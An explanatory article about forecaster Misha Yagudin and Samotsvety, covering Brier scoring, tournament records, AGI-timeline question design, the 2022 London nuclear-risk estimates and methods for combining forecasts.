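# Misha Yagudin on making and combining forecasts

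## Yagudin's forecasting work and how forecasts are scored

Misha Yagudin is a forecaster and research consultant. He works in judgmental forecasting, in which people assign numerical probabilities to future events, such as wars, elections or new technologies, by weighing whatever evidence they can find instead of relying on a single statistical model. He writes mostly on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to the EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting*, he, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland were the main founders of the forecasting group Samotsvety. The group became known for winning the first two seasons of CSET-Foretell, a public forecasting tournament on technology and security that began at Georgetown University. The tournament was later renamed INFER and is now the RAND Forecasting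 Initiative.

Yagudin also founded Arb Research, a consultancy, with Gavin Leech; the EA Forum dates this to 2021. In its first six months Arb worked on forecasting, vaccine strategy, AI risk, economics and grantmaking, among other things. It also compared amateur forecasters with domain experts, in work that the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, later published in an expanded version, as Leech notes in *Can policymakers trust forecasters?*

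Arb completed 37 projects in 2025, most of them private, with the equivalent of 4.8 full-time staff. Its review of that year, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research Work Portfolio*, lists "Misha" as an author. Yagudin's own work in 2026 is less clear. Arb's homepage in March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research*, listed Leech and Charles Dillon and described the year's work as building AI tools and investigating unscientific practices in the testing of AI systems. Samotsvety still invites consulting requests but has become quieter in public. As of May 2026, the newest post in its feed was Sempere's from October 2024, in which seven members estimated the chances of various catastrophes.

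Yagudin has not written a manual, so readers have to piece together his method from a few co-authored posts and the 269 comments on his forum profile. The posts include a 2021 report on prediction markets inside companies (markets whose prices serve as forecasts), the group's 2022 estimates of the nuclear risk to London, and its forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The comments cover subjects from sleep science to index funds, and many are two or three sentences long.

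One fragment gives the flavour. Another forum user had estimated how often the World Health Organization declares a global health emergency. Yagudin, in *All of Misha_Yagudin's Comments + Replies*, put the base rate at roughly 45%: seven declarations in the 15.5 years since the relevant rules came into force in mid-2007. The user thanked him and considered adopting the figure. (Strictly, 7 divided by 15.5 is the average number of declarations per year. If declarations arrive independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is nearer 36%. For a quick correction in a comment thread the difference hardly matters; in a scored tournament it would.)

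### Probability, odds and log odds

Forecasters often convert a probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), which is the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | As a ratio | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 to 999 | −6.9 |
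| 1% | 0.01 | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1 to 4 | −1.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 to 1 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 99 | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |

Converting probabilities to log odds is useful because the significance of a one-point change depends on the starting probability. Moving from 50% to 51% makes an event only slightly more likely, while moving from 0.1% to 1.1% makes it eleven times as likely. The first move is 0.04 in log odds and the second is 2.4.

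Odds also make it easy to update a forecast on new evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 20% chance, then learns of troop movements that are four times as likely if an invasion is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the odds by four, from 0.25 to 1, which is a probability of 50%.

A forecaster's probabilities should also be consistent over time, and one can check this before any outcome is known. Yagudin's example is someone who puts an event at 10% today but sees a 50% chance of later putting it at 30% or more. Half of 30% is 15%, so today's estimate should have been at least 15%. Another commenter in the same thread sketched a proof of the general rule that the chance of your probability rising by a factor of x can't be more than 1/x. The same commenter was somewhat puzzled to notice that no such rule holds for falls. A forecaster can consistently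 think their estimate will probably fall, as long as the less likely rise would be large enough to balance it. For example, someone at 10% can expect a 60% chance of dropping to 5% and a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%, because the average is still 10%.

### The Brier score

Consistency is easy to achieve, though, and someone can be perfectly consistent and still wrong about everything. To measure accuracy, forecasters compare their probabilities with what happened, usually using the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. A lower score is better.

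Say a forecaster gives a merger an 80% chance of going through. If it does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it collapses, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Could the forecaster do better by shading the number? Suppose the true chance is q and the forecaster states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term is zero only when p = q, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating an honest probability. If the true chance is 80%, forecasting 80% gives an expected score of 0.16. Inflating the forecast to 100% or hedging down to 60% gives a worse expected score of 0.20.

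The first term, q(1 − q), does not depend on the forecaster's skill. It is largest for a coin flip and close to zero for a near-certainty, so a raw Brier score depends heavily on which questions someone chose to answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from mid-2026, makes the same point about percentages of correct answers, noting that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive. In practice, forecasters can therefore only be measured against each other.

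The members' profiles in Samotsvety's *Team achievements* have a good example. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, Yagudin's Brier score was 0.185, against a median of 0.275. His colleague Vidur Kapur scored 0.276, which looks mediocre until one sees that the median he was up against was 0.372. Kapur had harder questions, and both men beat their field comfortably. (These figures are also on a different scale from the one above. Good Judgment Open adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so a yes/no forecast scores double, and a permanent 50% would earn 0.5.)

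The Brier score is poor at distinguishing between very small probabilities. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 0.1% scores 0.000001, a tiny difference for forecasts that disagreed by a factor of ten. It would take an enormous number of such questions to find out which forecaster was right.

### Samotsvety's record

CSET-Foretell ranked people by relative Brier score, which compares a forecaster with others on the same questions; a negative score is better than the field. Team scores are totals over many questions, so they can go well beyond the range possible on a single question. In the 2020 season, Samotsvety, whose members were then Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, scored −0.912, and the second-best team scored −0.062. In 2021, Samotsvety scored −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for a group of professional forecasters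 that the tournament had entered. Yagudin individually placed seventh in 2020 and third in 2021.

The 2021 scores changed over time. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* (2022) lists the team at −2.43 and the runner-up at −1.039. Much of the change probably came from questions that closed late, some as late as September 2023. The team was first in both versions. Vox journalists, quoted in Samotsvety's *Media mentions*, found that the four most accurate forecasters in INFER's history all belonged to the group, and that the gap between them and fifth place was bigger than the gap between fifth and tenth.

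Yagudin's results on individual questions help explain a lead like this. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists his relative scores, where lower is better, on 20 questions that closed between January 2022 and September 2023. He beat the field on 17 of them. His best results were on whether the chipmaker NVIDIA would complete its purchase of Arm (−0.195), whether the United States would have the world's fastest supercomputer (−0.165), and how many Americans would tell pollsters they had an unfavourable view of China (−0.162). He scored only −0.003 or −0.007 on several questions about Chinese military action. None occurred, and presumably almost everyone had predicted that, so nobody could gain much. His standing therefore comes mostly from questions on which informed people disagreed, and it is very weak evidence of how well he forecasts events with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

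Yagudin did slightly worse than the field, at +0.022, on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Samotsvety reached fourth place on another site, Insight Prediction, and acknowledges that it did so through one large bet that the invasion would happen. One can't conclude much from either result, because each depends on a single question.

### Superforecasters, and why the questions have to be new

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency in the early 2010s. The researchers took the most accurate few percent of their volunteers at the end of a season, put them in teams together, and watched how they did on the following season's questions. The company that grew out of the project still awards the title. Eight of Samotsvety's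 members hold it, by the group's own list; Yagudin's profile there doesn't mention it, and his reputation rests on the tournament results. (Software has since caught up with many holders of the title. Astral Codex Ten judged in mid-2026 that the best AI systems and the best human forecasters were too close to tell apart, with people perhaps slightly ahead outside finance.)

That selection picked people first and then scored them on new questions, and this order matters a great deal. If 1,024 people each call ten coin flips, on average one of them will get all ten right, but that person should expect to get only five of the next ten. Any group chosen for its high scores contains some people who are good and some who were lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over. Real tournaments show the effect too. Of the ten best humans in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions,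 only two were in the top ten again when Astral Codex Ten looked at the interim results for summer.

Yagudin raised this problem in an EA Forum exchange about a tournament run by FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. He asked how FFI had picked its superforecasters, since one should first find the people who are doing well and then evaluate them on new questions. A passage he quoted gave the Norwegian superforecasters a standardised Brier score of −0.36, almost the same as the −0.37 for the initial forecasts of the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters. (A standardised score measures distance from the average in standard deviations, and negative scores are better than average.) The similarity looked like an independent replication of the Good Judgment Project's famous result.

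Paal Fredrik Skjørten Kvarberg, citing Beadle's 2022 report on the tournament, explained that the selected forecasters were the 60 best participants overall. The tournament ran continuously for three years, and many questions stayed open past the end of the year in which FFI asked them, so Beadle had seen no sensible way to name a new group each year. Yagudin asked whether FFI had selected and evaluated these people on the same data, adding, "This seems concerning." Kvarberg confirmed that Beadle had used the same 150 questions for both.

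But Kvarberg also pointed to a second analysis in the report. Beadle had identified the top 100 forecasters on the first 25 questions and then measured their accuracy on the other 125, and they had stayed accurate. (Kvarberg added that he had not studied the report very thoroughly and might be mistaken.)

This is the right kind of test, and if Kvarberg read it correctly, it answers the more important half of the worry by showing that some of the Norwegian forecasters really were better than others and that their early success wasn't just luck. But the −0.36 is for a different and smaller group, chosen after all 150 outcomes were known, and it probably makes them look better than they were. It is hard to say by how much. Luck averages out over 150 questions far better than over ten coin flips, so the distortion could be small. But the advantages in the passage Yagudin quoted were also small,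 at 0.06 over regular forecasters and 0.1 over defence researchers who had access to classified information. A defence ministry would care about the second comparison, and a modest amount of luck from choosing the group afterwards could account for a good part of that advantage.

Samotsvety's own record does better on the same test. After the 2020 season, anyone could have named the three-person team as the best in CSET-Foretell, and in 2021 it won again by a wider margin. Some questions came back in updated form, but their outcomes were new, as the test requires. For instance, both seasons asked about American attitudes to China in the same annual survey, and Yagudin beat the field each time, by 0.064 in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's results for 2021 and by 0.162 a year later.

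## Defining a question and splitting it into steps

Tournament organisers write the questions and rule on the answers, but outside a tournament forecasters have to do both themselves. When the AI research group Epoch asked Samotsvety in January 2023 for an updated estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, the forecasters first had to decide what would count as arrival.

### When AGI counts as having arrived

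Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023), in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, adapted a question from the forecasting site Metaculus. They were forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do whatever a capable person can. By their definition, it arrives when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test. In a Turing test, judges converse with an AI and with people and try to tell which is which. The group's version had these conditions:

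- The judges make an honest effort to unmask the AI, and the people make an honest effort to show that they are human.
- The AI's human rival answers knowledge questions better than 95% of the population, and can consult experts.
- To pass, the AI must seem more human than at least a third of the people, in the eyes of at least half of the judges.

The three authors admitted that this definition was imperfect, since judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had become hugely capable and valuable. They told the forecasters to read it "in spirit" to avoid arguments over edge cases.

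A forum user called aogara thought it an odd thing to forecast. An AI might transform the economy, or be able to take over the world, while judges could still recognise it as a machine. Conversely, an AI might pass the test and change little, because of regulation or because it cost more than human labour, and it might pose no great danger either. aogara wanted separate forecasts of economic impact and of existential risk. Another suggestion was the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds 130% of every earlier year's, which would register a transformation even if AI overpowered humanity and GDP collapsed. (Sempere replied that GDP is a bad measure anyway, because it misses value like Wikipedia's.)

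Yagudin agreed and pointed to the "in spirit" instruction, which he hoped made the forecast more informative. aogara partly accepted this, but replied that people think of AGI too much as a single thing, and that the concept the group had in mind breaks down in important ways.

aogara seems to have the better of this exchange. Reading a definition in spirit takes care of the AI that fails on a technicality. It doesn't help if economic upheaval and the danger of a takeover come ten years apart, because then there is no single date to forecast. It also makes disagreements hard to read. The eight forecasters' probabilities of AGI by 2030 ran from 20% to 40%, and some of that gap may have been about the meaning of the question.

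On average, the forecasters gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The year by which each gave it a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060. These figures record what careful forecasters thought in early 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out.

AI systems have since passed several Turing tests, though not this one. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen evaluated models including OpenAI's GPT-4.5. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reports that 284 people took part in eight five-minute rounds. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI side by side and then picked the human. According to Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026), interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a carefully written character. An experiment in Finnish, *Cultural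 Competence in Context* (2026), had a similar outcome, although the researchers had expected the language to cause the model more trouble. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

A five-minute test against another participant falls far short of a contest with a well-informed person who can consult experts. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) dismisses an earlier pass as success at "a very simple version" of the test, and adds that a perfect imitation of a human should win only half the time. If so, a 73% win rate suggests that the judges poorly understood how people chat. The models also did better when told to act like ordinary people than they did as polished assistants, so the test partly rewards hiding what an AI can do.

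Stricter wording has its own problems. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was still open in October 2025, with an estimate of May 2029. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) depended on one competition awarding a medal for passing the test, and the site closed it as "Ambiguous" in March 2025.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the head of NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said that he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Someone who agrees with them could already score the 2023 forecasts by the spirit of the question and find that they predicted AGI too late, but the forecasts can't yet be scored by the written test.

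### Probabilities attached to advice

Yagudin was stricter about other people's questions. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Siméon Campos, posting as simeon_c (2022), argued that AI governance strategy should depend on whether AGI comes before or after 2030, and put a percentage on each line of a summary table. The table mixed predictions, such as "Some governments will be in the race (80%)", with advice, such as "Build the AI safety community in China (80%)".

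Yagudin said he was quite confused about what the second kind of percentage meant. "Build the AI safety community in China" is a recommendation, so it can't be true or false, and it is unclear what has an 80% chance. Campos had explained in a note that the number was the likelihood that a strategy is more promising under one timeline than under the other, but Yagudin didn't find this much clearer. On a naive reading, the author is comparing two of his own estimates, and people are normally sure which of two numbers is larger. Other readings would make sense (perhaps an 80% chance of still holding the view after a month of study), but the author has to specify one.

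His last objection, which he thought was probably the most important, was that even a clear answer would be of little use to a reader deciding where to spend money. That reader needs to know how much better community building becomes if AGI is further off. An 80% chance that it is slightly better would justify a very different budget from an 80% chance that it is ten times better.

Campos replied that he had hesitated between giving vague probabilities and giving none. He said vague ones show how confident he is and help people disagree with him, but also make his claims look more rigorous than they are. That is a fair defence, since his readers did learn that he was less sure about not publicising AGI risk (60%) than about China. Yagudin answered that he could sense the "vibes" of the numbers and had different ones, but that it is hard to disagree with a vibe you may have misread. He saw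 forecasting questions as a way to make such impressions concrete.

Campos managed this himself elsewhere in the thread, while arguing with another commenter about whether governments would work closely with AI companies by 2030. He proposed a test that two people could bet on: a national government spends more than a billion dollars in one year on a collaboration with a lab to speed up AGI research.

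### The risk of dying in London

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, people in the effective altruism community were wondering whether to leave large cities. Yagudin and seven other forecasters estimated the risk of dying from a nuclear explosion in London within the next month. Five of the eight were from Samotsvety.

They defined the outcome as a fraction instead of a yes or no. The answer would be zero if no nuclear weapon hit London that month. Otherwise, it would be the share of people in London killed, adjusted down for the share of reasonable people who had already left because of warning signs. This adjustment was explicitly subjective and makes the question nearly impossible to score, but it fits the decision, because someone who plans to leave when things get worse faces less risk than someone who will stay regardless.

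Few people can tell intuitively whether such a risk is one in ten thousand or one in a million. The forecasters therefore split it into steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. For example, the 18% in the second row below is the chance of a strike on London if Russia and NATO are already using nuclear weapons on each other.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
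|---|---|---|
| A nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO kills at least one person within the month | 0.067% | 0.067% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 0.012% |
| Informed, unbiased people are not able to escape beforehand | 25% | 0.0030% |
| Someone still in London dies | 78% | 0.0024% |

So 0.00067 × 0.18 × 0.25 × 0.78 is about 0.000024, or 24 micromorts. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. For a person with 50 years left, this risk means losing about ten hours of life on average. The forecasters judged that for most people, the lost work and hassle of leaving London would outweigh that loss, so they did not recommend leaving.

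J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear strategy researcher and former Senate foreign relations staffer, reviewed the forecast two weeks later in *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast* (Scoblic, 2022). He thought several of the probabilities were too low, and he disliked the units. He wrote that counting nuclear war in micromorts or lost hours makes it sound like the time taken by a short daily nap, and he was 95% sure that policymakers would not take forecasts in such "bloodless terms" seriously. He granted that the units help individuals decide what to do, which was their purpose in this case.

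Scoblic would have split the question differently, starting with a conventional war between Russia and NATO, since one would almost certainly come before a nuclear exchange. The two sides have come close to fighting and held back many times, so a forecaster has some history to reason from. The extra step also makes it obvious that Londoners would probably get some warning. Some of the eight forecasters had started with a conventional war.

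Leaving out a step can also hide an assumption. Sempere put the chance of a strike on London, given an exchange, at about 5%, partly because he thought defences might intercept the missile. After a commenter pointed out that London has no significant missile defence, Sempere raised his estimate to perhaps 8–10% and wished he had estimated interception separately from the start.

The escape step caused the biggest misunderstanding. Scoblic found it confusing and took it to mean the chance that people could get out of London after Russia and NATO had begun a nuclear war but before a weapon reached the city. He thought roads would be jammed and there might be very little time, so he put the chance of failing to escape at 70%. The forecasters had in mind people who would leave much earlier. In a reply signed "Misha and Nuño", they pointed to Robert Wiblin, a podcast host in the same community,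 who had published a list of his own triggers for leaving London.

Replacing 25% with 70% raises the result from 24 to 66 micromorts. Yagudin and Sempere noted that this step accounted for almost a factor of three in a disagreement of roughly a factor of ten or more. Scoblic then agreed that people following Wiblin's triggers would have a better chance, but he doubted that many readers would follow them, or would stay away for months if they did. He suggested that the question should describe the expected behaviour in more detail. Much of the apparent dispute about nuclear war between an expert and a group of generalists was therefore about what "beforehand" meant.

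### Checking the steps against a direct estimate

The group returned to London in October 2022, when Russia was losing ground and hinting at nuclear weapons. Sempere and Yagudin (2022), in *Samotsvety nuclear risk update October 2022*, used new steps. The seven forecasters' combined answers were 5.3% that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in the next month, 2.5% that nuclear conflict would then spread beyond Ukraine within a month, and 14% that London would be hit within a month of that. Multiplied, these give 0.019%. (WIRED, quoted by Samotsvety, found this hard to compare with the March figure, which covered one month where the new chain could cover three.)

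This time the forecasters also estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London in October without splitting the question into steps. This estimate was 0.066%, more than three times as high as the one made with steps.

The two numbers measure slightly different things, but the differences explain little of the gap. The chain covers up to three months, which should make its figure the larger one. Its second and third steps also don't quite match, because the second question was about conflict spreading beyond Ukraine and the third was conditional on it having reached NATO. A weapon used in Belarus would satisfy only the second, so the multiplied figure is if anything too high. The chain does leave out routes that bypass Ukraine, such as an accidental launch, which the direct estimate includes. But the group put the chance of a strike on London in October at only 0.006% if Russia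 did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and adding that brings the chain to about 0.025%.

Sempere thought a threefold difference was fairly normal for events below 1%, and gave more weight to the multiplied figure. Dan Keys, a commenter, compared each forecaster's direct estimate with the product of their own steps. Samotsvety (2022) published all the individual answers, so anyone can repeat the comparison. The last column below adds each forecaster's estimate for routes that bypass Ukraine, which Keys left out.

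| Forecaster | Steps multiplied | Direct estimate | Direct ÷ multiplied | Direct ÷ (steps plus other routes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62% | 1% | 0.62 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.054% | 0.056% | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.0026% | 0.1251% | 48 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.00000005% | 0.000001% | 20 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.0018% | 0.0144% | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.0048% | 0.12% | 25 | 9 |
| 7 | 0.175% | 0.1% | 0.57 | 0.6 |

Keys knew that the direct question covered more routes, but expected the two figures to be close and considered ratios of 8 and above implausible. That judgment was too harsh on forecasters 3 and 4. Forecaster 3 gave a 0.125% chance of a strike on London even if Russia used no nuclear weapon in Ukraine, so nearly all of the estimated risk came from other routes. Weighting that by the 98% chance of no use in Ukraine and adding the 0.0026% risk through Ukraine gives 0.1251%, exactly the direct answer, so the forecaster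 had presumably done this calculation. Forecaster 4's answers are also consistent with each other, although a probability of one in a hundred million is strangely confident. The answers from forecasters 5 and 6 are not consistent in this way.

Keys's other consistency check compared the forecasts for a month with those for a year. Forecaster 5 put the chance of the conflict spreading if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine at 1% within a month and 15% within a year, so only 7% of the year's risk fell in the first month. Forecaster 3's share was 9%. On the question about London, two forecasters had shares of 17% and 20%. Keys found all four implausibly low, since nuclear escalation would surely happen fast if it happened at all. The share matters to anyone who plans to leave home once Russia uses a nuclear weapon, because it determines whether to pack for two weeks or six months.

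Yagudin agreed with Keys that these figures deserved suspicion, as did the outliers Keys had also criticised. But he didn't find the low ratios very implausible. He argued that the first weeks after a nuclear strike would be the most uncertain, but also the time when governments made emergency calls, the battlefield froze and everyone tried hardest not to escalate. The uncertainty and the restraint might roughly cancel out. If they did, each month would carry about a twelfth of the year's risk, or 8%, which is almost exactly what forecasters 3 and 5 had said. The argument is much weaker for the London question, where restraint has already failed and NATO is in a nuclear war.

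He had predicted the gap between the direct and multiplied estimates, because it is really hard to have a sense of such low probabilities without splitting them up. This supports splitting, but one of the forecasters pointed out in the October post that the steps require people to imagine a world in which someone has already broken the nuclear taboo, which nobody has experienced. Mistakes can also compound. If the estimates for three steps are each twice as high as they should be, the product is eight times too high.

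Another member of the group attributed some of the inconsistency to speed, because the group had worked more like an emergency response team than a research project. Yagudin thought they should have checked the numbers beforehand and discussed them with the forecasters. Someone could then have asked forecaster 6 why London's risk was 0.12% when their own answers came to 0.014%.

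## Combining several forecasts into one

The forecasters of October 2022 also had to combine seven answers to each question into one number. Their probabilities that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month were 27%, 4%, 2%, 0.1%, 9%, 8% and 7%. The simplest way to combine these is to average them, which gives 8.2%. Samotsvety instead removed the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds of the other five.

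### The geometric mean of odds

To calculate it, multiply the n forecasters' odds, o₁ to oₙ, together and take the n-th root:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The combined forecast is O turned back into a probability. Averaging the log odds and converting back gives the same answer.

The seven odds are 0.370, 0.0417, 0.0204, 0.0010, 0.0989, 0.0870 and 0.0753. The seventh root of their product is 0.0413, which is a probability of 4.0%. Without the highest and lowest forecasts, 27% and 0.1%, the fifth root of the product of the remaining odds is 0.0560, which is a probability of 5.3%. The last two columns below show how much each method depends on the most sceptical forecaster.

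| Method | Result | If the lowest forecast were 0.0001% | If the lowest forecaster had not taken part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.2% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| Median | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Same, extremes dropped | 5.3% | 5.3% | 6.7% |

The group first published 8.6%, which is higher than any of the four results. A reader worked out that it should have been 5.3%, and one of the group replied that the last forecast was missing from the calculation. Multiplying the four remaining odds and still taking the fifth root gives 8.6%, which amounts to counting the missing forecaster as 50%. The forecast for a whole year had the same error and fell from 23% to 16%. The correction also changed the post's main message. The group had reported that London's risk was about five times as high as in March, but after the correction it was less than twice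 as high.

In fixing the error, the group noticed how sensitive the numbers were to individual forecasters, so it looked for more forecasters. Two weeks later it had polled a few, and their forecasts were lower than the original aggregate. By then there had been new developments, so combining the old and new forecasts no longer made much sense.

### What dropping the extremes does

Removing the lowest and highest forecasts raised the October estimate from 4.0% to 5.3%, because in log odds the lowest (0.1%) is much further below the other answers than the highest (27%) is above them.

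The effect was far larger in March 2022, when the eight forecasters' estimates of the risk of dying in London ran from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts. Combining all the answers gave 3.1 micromorts. Dropping the highest and lowest gave 24, which the group adopted because the outliers were so extreme. The advice to stay in London would have been the same either way, but dropping the outliers multiplied the estimate by almost eight. This will often happen with rare events, because a forecaster can always add another zero after the decimal point but can't go above 100%.

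The dropped forecasts still have some influence. Samotsvety gave the example of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Dropping the ends leaves 1, 10 and 100, whose geometric mean is 10. If the person who said 0.1 had never taken part, the 1 would be dropped instead, and the result would be 31.6. So a very low forecast keeps the next lowest from being dropped, but its exact size doesn't matter. Sempere found this out in March, when he raised his estimate of a strike on London and the group's figure didn't move because his was still the lowest on that step.

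### Careless answers or real disagreement

Dan Keys, whose consistency checks had turned up some odd answers, concluded that not all seven forecasts were carefully considered, and that the mathematics of combining them was "mainly just helping to filter out the not-carefully-considered answers." On the question about Ukraine, the highest odds were 369 times the lowest, and this was one of the narrower ranges. One forecaster gave a 0.001% chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine within a year of a first strike there, while the next lowest answer was 1.5%. Another was 99.85% sure that London would be hit within a month if the conflict reached NATO, while the next highest answer was 50%.

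Sempere had similarly written in the post itself that he preferred the aggregate partly because he thought removing the minimum and maximum did a good job of filtering out the least accurate forecasts.

Yagudin found some of the outliers implausible too, but he had been a far outlier himself. He once gave a 10–20% chance to a national election ending in a tie, and 20–30% on a US Supreme Court case, when the crowd was near 0% on both. He didn't state how these turned out, but he seems to have meant them as successes, because he then listed failures. He had sometimes changed a forecast twentyfold and been wrong, and he had been "particularly wrong" about a Biden–Putin summit.

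A rule that always removes the outlier will sometimes discard the forecast of the only person who noticed something the others missed. Keys's answer was to ask the outliers whether they stood by their numbers and why. This seems clearly better than any formula when there are only seven people to ask.

For the risk to London as a whole, the group's figure of 0.019% was below the range of the three forecasters who had passed all of Keys's checks, though Keys also thought that combining the answers generally kept the estimates within that range. Multiplying each forecaster's own steps gives a higher figure for all three, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.25%, about thirteen times the published number. Three people chosen after the fact are a poor panel, and Keys's checks were too harsh on some of the others. But if the formula was meant to filter out careless answers, it did not do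 so very well here.

### The case for the formula, and the tests

The group took the method from Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who argued for it on the EA Forum in 2021. One of his reasons was that an arithmetic mean almost ignores very low forecasts. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it is still about 5% if the insider says 0.01%. The geometric mean of odds falls from 1.0% to 0.33%. (Yagudin and Sempere relied on this reasoning when they lowered a published average of nuclear-war estimates.)

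The computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden make the same point about calibrated experts, meaning experts whose 10% forecasts come true 10% of the time. A calibrated expert who says 0.1% must have very strong evidence, while one who says 50% may have none, so it makes sense for the combined forecast to be near 3% instead of 25%. They also point out in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* that if one expert gives a tiny probability to something that then happens, the combined forecast will be badly wrong too. The argument therefore depends on the experts being calibrated, which Keys doubted.

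Sevilla's other main argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are combined. Suppose two forecasters are at 10% and 50%, and both learn something that multiplies their odds by four. The geometric mean of their odds also goes up by a factor of four, from 1/3 to 4/3, which is a rise from 25% to 57% in probability. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 55% if they update first and 63% if they combine first. A critic replied that this consistency is not obviously a virtue, because new evidence should also change how much one trusts each expert, depending on who expected it.

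A commenter called Simon M then tested the formulas on resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, and Sevilla later extended the test to 899 questions. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Method | Recent forecasts count more | All forecasts count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.138 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Same, extremized with the best factor in hindsight | 0.111 | 0.126 |
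| Same, extremized away from the site's base rate | 0.106 | 0.120 |

The geometric mean beats the simpler methods in both columns. But giving more weight to recent forecasts helps more than changing the formula. An arithmetic mean of recent forecasts beats a geometric mean that includes older ones.

Newer tests, most of which combine the forecasts of AI systems, are less favourable to the formula. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, paired AI forecasters on ForecastBench, a large collection of forecasting questions. The arithmetic mean of the two forecasts did at least as well as both members for 66% of 1,121 pairs, and the geometric mean of odds did so for 61%. A weighted sum of the probabilities reached 96% when they learned each model's weight from half of the questions and tested it on the other half. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) likewise reports that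 a neural network trained to combine fifteen models' forecasts outperformed the classical formulas.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that averaging log odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities over repeated runs of a system. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), dropping the highest and lowest of ten AI forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.1142 and taking the median gave 0.1138, both about as good as a plain average. For human forecasters, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally beat the mean on tournament data, because outliers affect it less.

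These results conflict less than they seem to. When all the forecasts are between 10% and 90%, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by less than three percentage points, so no test will find much difference in their accuracy. They differ more when someone gives a forecast such as 0.1% or 0.001%, but the tests provide little evidence about those cases, because about 36% of the Metaculus questions resolved yes and the Brier score hardly changes from one tiny probability to another. The formula is a reasonable default for ordinary questions, but nobody has shown that it is the right one for estimating the probability of nuclear war.

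### Extremizing

Extremizing means raising the combined odds to a power d greater than 1, which pushes the forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The usual justification is that forecasters know different things. Suppose two people start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim, and both arrive at 25%. Each has evidence of 3 to 1 against the claim, and together these multiply to 9 to 1, so the right answer is 10%, lower than either forecast.

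With a different starting point, the correct adjustment to the same forecasts can go in the opposite direction. If both people had started at 10% and risen to 25%, each would have evidence of 3 to 1 in favour, and the right answer would be 50%. Both examples come from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

Sevilla was wary of extremizing at first because researchers tended to choose the factor d after seeing the outcomes. Simon M's early results supported this caution. A factor of 2.5 worsened the logarithmic scores, which punish confident mistakes heavily. Neyman suggested a smaller factor, and 1.5 improved the scores. This didn't impress Simon M, who said that Metaculus users had been underconfident before 2020 but mostly no longer were, so a factor fitted to old questions might not help with new ones. He added that one can always find a factor that would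 have helped in hindsight.

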